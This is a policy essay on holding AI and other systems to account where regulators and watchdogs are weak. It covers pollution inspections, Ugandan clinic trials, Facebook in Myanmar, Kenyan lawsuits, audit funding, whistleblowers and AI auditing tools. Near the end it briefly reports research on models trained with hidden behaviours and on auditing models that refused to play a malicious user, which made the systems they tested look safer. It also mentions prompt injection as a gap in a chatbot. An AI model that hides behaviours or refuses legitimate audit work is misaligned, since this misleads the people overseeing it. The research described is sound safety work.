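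Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one, based on a model fitted to about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. When free to choose, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year.

A made-up example shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 100 visits. If it picks plants at random, it will find about five of the polluters. If it picks at random from a list of 200 suspicious plants that includes 30 of the 50, it will find about 15.

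The random checks that worked in Ghana and Brazil are consistent with this, because they had a different purpose. An official who already knows that a problem is common, and has to reduce it with a few visits, should go where it is worst. The regulator in Gujarat could also have chosen its visits better, because Duflo and colleagues found that its information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

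Watchdogs can help a regulator decide where to inspect. A resident who sees black smoke at night can flag a plant with less effort than an inspector would need to find it. Tips about AI systems would cover problems less evenly, because people report stopped payments but seldom notice bias, so a regulator would do well to choose some inspections at random.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

If the authorities are weak, perhaps the people who use a service can fix its problems themselves. The best evidence for this came from Uganda, where nurses in rural clinics were often absent and patients had little say. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) randomly assigned 25 of 50 clinics to a community monitoring programme. Local organisations gave villagers a report card showing how their clinic compared with others. They then met the villagers and the staff separately, and brought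 them together to agree on a plan. The villagers were supposed to check that the staff kept to it.

After a year, the effects were very large for a programme of a few meetings. Under-five mortality was about 97 per 1,000 in the communities with the programme and 144 in the others. Staff were absent less, and more people used the clinics. The government had not given the clinics more money or supervised them more closely, so Björkman and Svensson concluded that pressure from patients had made the staff work harder. Donors and NGOs had good reason to hope that the same would be true everywhere.

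In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a programme modelled closely on the first. Their study covered 376 health centres and followed more than 14,000 households through three rounds of surveys.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 50 | 376 |
| Districts | 9 | 16 |
| Use of the clinics | Outpatient visits up 20% | No effect |
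| Deaths of children under five | Down 33% | No effect |
| Quality of care | Less absence, better treatment | Slightly better treatment |

The second trial did find that patients were a little more satisfied. It found no sign that they had monitored the staff more, so even the small improvement in treatment probably had another cause. Perhaps the staff responded to the meetings.

Uganda's under-five mortality roughly halved in the decade after 2006, so a nurse who turned up more often in 2015 had fewer deaths left to prevent. This probably explains some of the difference. But Raffler and colleagues also examined groups of clinics and households that they had chosen in advance, and the programme had not produced the earlier health gains in any of them.

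Chance is the less comfortable explanation. With only 25 clinics in the programme, a few unusually good or bad ones could move the average a lot, and people pay more attention to small trials that find large effects than to those that find nothing. In favour of the first result, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) reported that the gains were still there several years later. They also ran a version without report cards, which had no effect, and argued that villagers need facts about their own clinic to know what to demand. A lack of such facts can't explain the second trial's result, though, because its villagers got report cards too.

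The larger trial deserves more weight, because a government that planned to rely on community monitoring would be running it on a large scale. It doesn't show that the first trial's findings about those 25 clinics were wrong, and a programme run in 16 districts may have had less dedicated organisers than a small one.

Villagers in both trials could not dismiss a nurse, dock her pay or order more medicine. They could shame her, and she could promise to do better. A claimant who received a report card on the invented ministry's fraud scores would have even less influence, because she would never meet the people who set the cut-off and they would not live in her village.

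### Warnings to Facebook about Myanmar

When a government has no interest in repairing a harm, watchdogs can go to the company whose system contributes to it. People in Myanmar tried this with Facebook for years. For much of the last decade, most people there used little of the internet besides Facebook. Its algorithms determined which posts spread, and hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread widely.

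Reuters (2018) reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* that researchers and local activists had warned the company as early as 2013. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that their platform risked playing the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters found that early that year only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

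Facebook benefited from the local groups' help, which made its slow response harder to excuse. In September 2017 chain messages told Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and told Muslims that Buddhists were. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said in an interview that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter in April 2018 that they, not Facebook's systems, had found the messages and that they had emailed the company about them. The messages had been circulating for more than four days before Facebook acted. Zuckerberg apologised for not having made the organisations' role clear.

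A few volunteers had found the problem for a company with about 18 million users in Myanmar, but they could not force it to act. Facebook acted on a larger scale only after United Nations investigators, American senators and Reuters took up the issue. In August 2018, a year after the army's campaign began, it removed the pages of the army's commander-in-chief and other military figures, and it then hired about a hundred Burmese speakers by the end of the year. It also admitted that it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

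The army would have had guns and a motive without Facebook, and nobody can say how many people would have lived if the company had listened in 2015. But hiring a hundred reviewers three years earlier would have been a trivial expense for the company. The warnings weren't enough because Facebook faced no consequences for ignoring them until people it feared repeated them.

### Kenyan courts and the war in Ethiopia

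Kenya offered a court, which Myanmar's activists had lacked. From 2019 the contractor Sama employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts from much of Africa. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal after he tried to organise a union. In March 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued when they lost their jobs.

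A third case, filed in December 2022, concerns posts that the moderators were supposed to catch. During Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, made false accusations against him and indicated where he lived. His son Abrham reported the posts to Facebook. Gunmen shot the professor outside his home in November 2021, and about a week later the company told his son it would take down one of the posts. Abrham Meareg, Amnesty researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal NGO, want the court to order Meta to change how its algorithms promote violent posts, hire more moderators for the region, and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

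Meta argued in all three cases that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is not registered or based in Kenya. About the Ethiopian case, it also said that it bans incitement and had invested heavily in finding it, with staff who know the country's languages. Kenya's Court of Appeal decided in September 2024 that the moderators' cases could go ahead, and in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the Ethiopian one. That ruling came more than two years after the case was filed and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

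Even so, these rulings are remarkable because an Ethiopian whose own government was fighting the war persuaded a court in a neighbouring country to accept jurisdiction over an American company. That is much more than anyone in Myanmar achieved by writing letters. It also resembles the Buenos Aires case, where a judge could demand records that NGOs could only request.

The court had this power over Meta because the moderation happened in Nairobi, and that kind of work can move. Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, and Meta gave the contract to another firm. Kenya's government wants the jobs, and President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that the law was changing so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court in this way again. A country's politicians know that technology companies may hire elsewhere if it gets a reputation for holding them to account.

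### Borrowing strength from partners

John Braithwaite, who co-developed the theory of tripartism, has argued that a weak regulator doesn't need to do everything itself. In the usual version of his approach, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up a pyramid of tougher measures, from a warning to a fine to the loss of a licence. Firms cooperate early because they believe the regulator can impose the harshest penalties. A regulator with only three lawyers can't make that threat credible. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2006), Braithwaite proposed that such a regulator escalate by bringing in partners instead of imposing penalties, which he called networked escalation.

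In the invented country, a small data protection office might first ask the welfare ministry to test its fraud scores. If the ministry refused, the office could invite a university to examine the scores and an NGO to collect claimants' stories. Next it could approach the bank that lent the money for the software, and then the regulator in the software maker's home country. Each partner brings something the office lacks, such as statistical skill, public attention or control over money, so the office needs only enough staff to organise them. A ministry that expects these later steps may agree to test the scores when first asked.

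The best case for this idea is Gujarat, where the regulator wanted more information, let researchers into its work, and got better data from the engineering colleges that repeated auditors' measurements. New York is the best case against it, because the department there already had partners that most regulators lack, including Cornell, the ACLU and a technology office in the same city government, and made little use of them. Braithwaite's proposal is for a regulator that is willing but weak. It helps less where the regulator doesn't much want to act, and in many countries the regulator answers to the ministry it would have to confront.

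Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) starts from the opposite situation, in which the government itself is the obstacle. It describes a "boomerang" in which local groups that can't influence their own government send information to allies abroad, who get their own governments or international bodies to press the first government. Under Argentina's military dictatorship, human rights groups got evidence of disappearances to foreign organisations, and the United States cut military aid. In 1978 the generals agreed to let an inter-American human rights commission visit in return for the release of American export credit. Unlike the bank that lent to Azerbaijan, the United States had made the money conditional on the concession.

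Keck and Sikkink also describe when a boomerang is likely to work. The target has to care about something the allies control, such as aid, trade or its reputation. Campaigns work best when the issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people and the chain of responsibility is short and clear. Myanmar met these conditions as well as any case about an algorithm could. As the theory predicts, pressure on Facebook did eventually come back from Washington and Geneva, but it took about five years from the first warnings. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that pressure will arrive in time.

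The Ethiopian lawsuit has the same advantages. It concerns one murdered man, his son and particular posts. It also has foreign allies, including the British legal group Foxglove, although they are helping the petitioners use a Kenyan court instead of pressing a government. A biased welfare score would be much harder to campaign against in this way. The harm is money that people didn't receive, it is visible only in statistics, and responsibility is spread across a ministry, a contractor and perhaps a foreign software company. A campaigner would do best to start with one family that went hungry, as reporters did in Telangana, and bring in the statistics afterwards.

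One of the allies' methods requires no outside money. Keck and Sikkink call it accountability politics, which means holding governments to promises they have already made. Adams and colleagues found that about 126 of 135 governments had made some commitment on responsible AI, but their average score for carrying it out was about 35 out of 100. Embarrassing governments over unkept promises works only if they value their reputation, but a ministry that wants to look modern may care about its reputation.

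### When there are few people to send the message

Neither theory removes the need for local watchdogs. Foreign allies rely on them to learn about cases, and a regulator can recruit NGOs only if some already exist. In Myanmar the warnings came from a few people who read Burmese, understood the threat and knew somebody at Facebook. If the army had jailed them in 2014, the outside world would have learned much later what people were posting.

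Both ideas let a tiny group achieve far more than it could alone, because it needs only reliable evidence and a few contacts rather than its own lawyers, statisticians or audience. For a country with one competent NGO, that is a much more realistic aim than building a complete set of auditors, journalists and regulators.

But the helpers are scarce too. Suppose a foreign legal charity can take five new cases a year, and a hundred groups from around the world ask for its help. If it wins half of its cases, a group that asks has a chance of

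5 ÷ 100 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

That is better than nothing, which is what the group could expect at home, but it is still a poor system. Clifford Bob argued in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) that international NGOs, too, consider more than the severity of the abuse. They favour groups whose cause fits their own agenda and whose leaders speak their language and know how to deal with the press. A rural organisation whose members speak only Amharic or Telugu may have the stronger case and still lose their support to a better-connected group in the capital.

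Companies ration their attention in a similar way. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public internal documents indicating that 87% of the time the company budgeted for training its systems to recognise misinformation went to the United States, where fewer than a tenth of its daily users lived. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it left out outside fact-checkers. If the figure is even roughly right, the places with the fewest watchdogs also got the least checking from Facebook itself.

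Asking for foreign help can also expose a group to foreign-agent laws, or to a prosecution like the one that closed Golos. Working with a domestic partner, such as a court, an auditor-general or a rival politician, carries less of that risk. In New York, the Comptroller, another public office rather than an NGO, embarrassed the department and could call 311 without anyone's permission.

A success in one country can sometimes spare many groups elsewhere the effort. If the Kenyan court ordered Meta to change how its algorithms rank violent posts, people in countries with no watchdogs might benefit without having complained. But Meta could make the change only where the court has jurisdiction. One employer in New York did something similar when it stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city but kept it everywhere else.

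## Helping a few watchdogs do more

Foreign courts and allies can take on only a few cases, which leaves hundreds of AI systems unchecked. The organisations that pay for those systems could get many more of them checked by requiring it in their contracts.

### Conditions on the money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks, aid agencies and foundations to fund an AI system only if an independent evaluator examines it and publishes the results. The system's budget would cover the evaluation, which would be more thorough for systems with more power over people. This would give evaluators access and get their findings published, because the ministry would have to agree to both before it received any money.

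They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Setting aside 2% of the money for evaluation would provide $7 million to $12 million a year. At an assumed $100,000 each, that would pay for 70 to 120 evaluations a year, compared with fewer than twenty published in the past decade.

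From 2003, banks that adopted the Equator Principles did something similar by requiring borrowers to assess the environmental and social harm of their projects, and a profession grew up to do the work. Such conditions seem to work best when failing to meet them can delay a payment. For example, compliance with rules requiring researchers to make their papers free to read reached over 80% once funders tied grant payments to it.

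Eticas's thirteen assessments with GIZ, which ran from 2022 to 2026, are the best evidence that evaluation is practical in poorer countries. They covered systems such as landslide warnings in Rwanda, coffee-yield estimates in Uganda and farming advice in Kenya and India. The assessors reviewed documents, code and data, questioned the developers alongside local experts, and wrote a report with suggested fixes.

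They found problems in every system. The Ugandan coffee project needed a better balance of men and women in its training data, and had to remove farmers' identities before releasing any records. The developers of the farming chatbot had tested its answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that override the chatbot's own. It was also unclear who would be responsible for bad advice if several organisations supplied the data and model.

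These assessments are weaker evidence for a binding rule because they were voluntary, lighter than audits and unrewarded, and most of the systems were at an early stage, when fixes are cheap. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no cost figures. The assessment guide says that repairs depend on each team's commitment and resources. A ministry whose software is already stopping payments would have much more to hide and more to rebuild.

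Funders can also have reasons to hide an audit's findings. Even a funder that prompts an audit may not publish it, as happened with the child-welfare model. A bank that has lent money for a biased system may prefer to keep the findings private, so the loan contract should make publication automatic, and neither the borrower nor the loan officer should choose the evaluator.

A funding condition works on a hostile government only while that government needs the money and the funder is willing to withhold it. Azerbaijan's lenders were unwilling to do so. India's $1.25 billion AI mission and Brazil's AI plan are national programmes, so a foreign funder has little leverage over them. These governments could put the same clause in their own purchasing contracts, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect such clauses to outlast changes of government better than AI laws do. But a ministry that doesn't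 want an audit will not require one in its contracts.

### Sharing auditors and the bill

A small country may have too few AI systems to keep a specialist team busy. Several countries could share a team, as five Caribbean states have shared a telecommunications authority, ECTEL, since 2000. ECTEL gives technical advice to national commissions, which issue the licences. A regional AI auditor could likewise do the testing and leave penalties to each country. Sharing would save the most work where neighbours buy the same product, since much of one audit would apply in every country.

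There seems to be no regional AI auditor yet to learn from. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose regional bodies to accredit auditors, and networks through which countries in the Global South could share methods and test data in local languages. Without these, countries would probably rely on foreign auditors. Evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards, and its founding members are all in the United States or Britain, according to Brundage and colleagues.

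They also list other ways to pay auditors, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or large customers. They recommend none of these because they found so little evidence on them. Gujarat's central payment is still the best test, and it was introduced alongside random assignment and backchecks.

A levy of just 0.01% on the $582 billion that corporations invested in AI in 2025 would raise about $58 million, more than half the estimated combined budget of the international network of safety institutes. Most poor countries could not collect such a levy because the companies are based elsewhere, but they could charge it on their own AI purchases. In Brazil, 1% of the national AI plan's budget would be $42.5 million, about twice what the plan gives to oversight.

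Steady money matters because people will not train for work that may never arrive. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required yearly third-party audits but delayed them to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators then dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluations only if the company can find qualified assessors. This exception is fair to a company that has looked hard, but it also excuses companies from hiring auditors when there are too few.

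Public inspectors would not depend on fees, and a law could let them enter offices and demand records. An inspectorate for frontier AI might need hundreds of people, but inspecting ordinary government software takes far fewer, and most countries already have a national audit office. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six failed its basic requirements. Audit offices in five European countries had already published a shared guide to auditing machine learning, which others can use for free.

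The Dutch government gave its auditors access and let them publish their findings. A hostile government can cut an audit office's budget or replace its head. A regional auditor's staff and money would be safer abroad, but the government could still refuse its auditors access.

### Insiders and the people they tell

Employees who work on a system already have the access that outsiders must ask for. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing may suit AI because trade secrecy and copyright can block other kinds of disclosure.

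Speaking up can cost AI company employees a lot of money. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

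*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. The sample contains only people whose reports got through and became famous, so it cannot show how often whistleblowing works.

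California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers at AI companies some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law, and that staff responsible for critical safety risks can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

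The law protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not explicitly protect those who tell the public. An engineer who takes her evidence to a reporter or an NGO therefore does so at her own risk. The law helps watchdogs only indirectly, if an official acts on an employee's report.

A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would go further by protecting warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal, but in August they were still pressing Congress to improve it.

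Employees, contractors and shareholders of AI providers have been able to report confidentially to the EU's AI Office since November 2025, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can answer follow-up questions without giving their names, as the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The European criminal law journal eucrim reported that the office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and that legal protection against retaliation was due to start on 2 August 2026.

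Outsiders can complain through a separate route, open to individuals and organisations, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to identify themselves, which suits an established NGO better than a frightened individual.

Neither the AI Office nor New York's attorney general appears to have published a count of insiders' reports, so the number of people using their reporting channels is unknown. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). California's attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of insiders' reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency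 Law for Frontier Models*. Under the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so watchdogs may learn how many insiders spoke up but little about what they said.

An insider also needs someone with the time and power to act. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs one of the most successful whistleblower programmes, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite a staff of 30 to 50 for sorting the tips. If the staff numbered 40, each person would sort about 625 tips a year, or two or three every working day.

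The SEC at least has investigators who can follow up on good tips. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's attorney general needs more AI expertise and has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal. Even a well-documented warning could therefore reach the right office without leading to any action.

Rewards might persuade more insiders to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalty, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because insiders may give up very well-paid careers. But 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be only $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo had at stake. Rewards of this kind need large penalties and a regulator willing to impose them.

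None of this protects an official in the invented welfare ministry, who would have to report her employer to the government it belongs to. A foreign lender could take her report instead. The World Bank already accepts reports of fraud in projects it finances, and it could accept reports about software too. She would still need to hide her identity, because the bank cannot stop the ministry from dismissing or prosecuting her.

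### AI that helps check AI

AI tools can make up for much of the shortfall in detection when a team has data but too few people to go through it. After the US Justice Department released about three million pages on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in January 2026, The New York Times built an AI agent to search them. The agent turned reporters' questions into database searches and returned answers with citations they could check. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 journalists used it and that it contributed to at least 20 stories.

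A two-person newsroom doesn't have engineers, as the Times does. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small language models on ordinary newsroom hardware, a setup closer to a small newsroom's means. The models could cite documents accurately, but how often they made things up varied greatly with the model and the collection of documents. A reporter would have to test a model on her own documents before relying on it.

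AI can also do simple inspections cheaply. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) sent an AI agent to the web pages where Californians can ask data brokers for their personal data. The agent looked for dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct users. It completed 81% of the visits at an average cost of about $0.52 per broker. At those rates, checking 1,000 brokers would cost about $520 and leave about 190 for people to check by hand. The paper recommends using such agents to decide where humans should look, which is especially useful to an understaffed watchdog.

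Several AI models together can catch more problems than one model alone. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for mistakes in 50 tasks from tests of AI agents. Together they found 20 of 24 known problems in under 12 minutes for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. On another set of tests, the same approach produced 114 likely findings, but the maintainers had confirmed only some of these when the paper came out. Sorting real problems from false alarms can therefore become the new bottleneck for both the watchdog and a regulator that receives its complaints.

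Small organizations can also pool their tests. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers hospitals, employers and NGOs that each hold a few realistic cases, such as job applications, that they cannot share for privacy reasons. Each organization runs its cases through the AI model and shares only the totals. Seven organizations with 100 local and 100 foreign surnames each would together have about the 700 of each needed to detect a gap like the one in the welfare example.

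The danger is that one of them may be working for the model's provider. Suppose the model rejects 10% of applicants with local surnames and 15% of those with foreign ones. Six honest groups would together report 60 rejections out of 600 for local surnames and 90 out of 600 for foreign ones. If the seventh falsely reported 40 out of 100 and 10 out of 100, both totals would come to 100 out of 700, and the gap would vanish. The others could spot this lie by comparing figures, but a participant that claimed a much larger sample could cancel the gap with less suspicious rejection rates.

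Developers can use the same tools, usually with better access. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that automated auditing agents helped test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before it was released to the public. Developers can also search their models' internals and training records. Cheaper tools therefore help outsiders check more systems but may not help them catch up with developers.

The tools also miss things. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models that researchers had given hidden behaviours. Some tools turned up relevant evidence, but the AI agents running the investigation failed to use it. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended on how the researchers had trained it into the model, so a tool that works on a test model may fail on a real one.

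Many watchdogs would also rent these tools from companies they check. A provider can raise its prices, close an account or log what an investigator asks, and its model may refuse the work. *ANCHOR* found that existing auditing models either refused to play a malicious user or failed to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested system look safer than it is. Models that run on the watchdog's own computers avoid some of this dependence, but the watchdog must buy and maintain the hardware. A watchdog could also use rival companies' models and compare their answers.

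AI tools are most likely to remain useful under a hostile government when they work on records that are already public or outside the country. They would not have given Amnesty access to Telangana's welfare system, and they cannot give an NGO the right to sue or make a regulator punish what it finds.

### Making the owner prove the system is safe

Outsiders would have less to find if the owner of a system had to prove that it works before using it. Drug makers already need approval before selling a medicine. Under a similar rule, the welfare ministry could not use a fraud score to stop anyone's payments until an independent authority had seen proper tests of the score.

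Requiring approval makes the outsider's job much easier. An NGO would only have to show that a system was missing from a public list of approved systems, rather than prove that it was biased. A claimant could then ask a court to cancel the decision. This still requires a regulator that can understand the tests and refuse approval, and a court that will enforce the refusal against a ministry. Most of the countries that Adams and colleagues studied have no independent AI oversight body.

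A country without such a body could rely partly on another country's approval. Many countries with small drug regulators use the World Health Organization's list of medicines it has assessed. But AI systems work less reliably across countries than medicines do, as the Indian tests of face and speech recognition showed. A country could accept a foreign approval of the software's security and documentation, and check locally how the software performs on the people it will score.

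Approval delays useful systems as well as bad ones, and an overloaded regulator may hand the work back to the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An approval would also need to lapse after any major change to an AI system, since developers frequently alter their systems without giving outside assessors early access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

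Liability makes companies pay for the harm their software causes, so a company that expects to lose in court has a reason to test its software even if no auditor ever visits. But a victim has to know that the software hurt her, find a lawyer and prove her case. The law can help by making the company hand over evidence or by presuming a defect if the company refuses. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, do both.

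Those rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a missing welfare payment. The claimant would need other laws, and judges willing to rule against her government. If the judges are unwilling, liability helps only when a foreign company supplied the software and a court abroad will hear the case.

Insurance can turn a distant risk of being sued into a yearly bill. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may inspect its customers or charge careless ones more. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with boiler inspections. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI Underwriting Company, see insurers as natural clients for AI auditors because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. They want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies, and to require frontier developers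 that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

A boiler explosion is hard to miss, and the insurer pays for the damage, but biased software may cost an insurer almost nothing. Suppose a fault deprives 1,000 people of $500 each, and 1% of them sue and win. The harm is $500,000, but the insurer pays only $5,000, so it would not spend $20,000 on an audit to prevent the fault. Insurance therefore works as a check only if courts make wrongdoers pay for most of the harm they cause. An insurer also has no reason to publish what it finds, and a ministry that pays claims from the treasury may not buy insurance.

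### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | Conditions it requires | Against a hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' conditions | Access and publication | A funder willing to stop payment; an evaluator whom the borrower does not choose | Works while the government needs the money |
| Shared auditors and central funds | Detection | Steady money; a right of entry; random assignment and backchecks | Staff and money can stay abroad, but the government can refuse entry |
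| Public inspectorates | Access and detection | Trained staff; legal powers; political independence | Weak, because the government controls budgets and appointments |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Access | A safe channel; a recipient with staff and power to act; large penalties if rewards are a share of them | Only if the recipient is abroad and the insider stays hidden |
| AI tools | Detection | Data or system access; people to check the results; more than one supplier | Works on public records and data held abroad |
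| Approval before use | Access and consequences | A regulator able to refuse; fresh approval after major changes; courts that enforce it | Weak for the government's own systems |
| Liability | Consequences | Victims who know of the harm; access to evidence; independent courts | Only against a company that a foreign court can reach |
| Insurance | Detection and consequences | Courts that make owners pay; insurers able to measure the risk | Weak, because the state can go without insurance |
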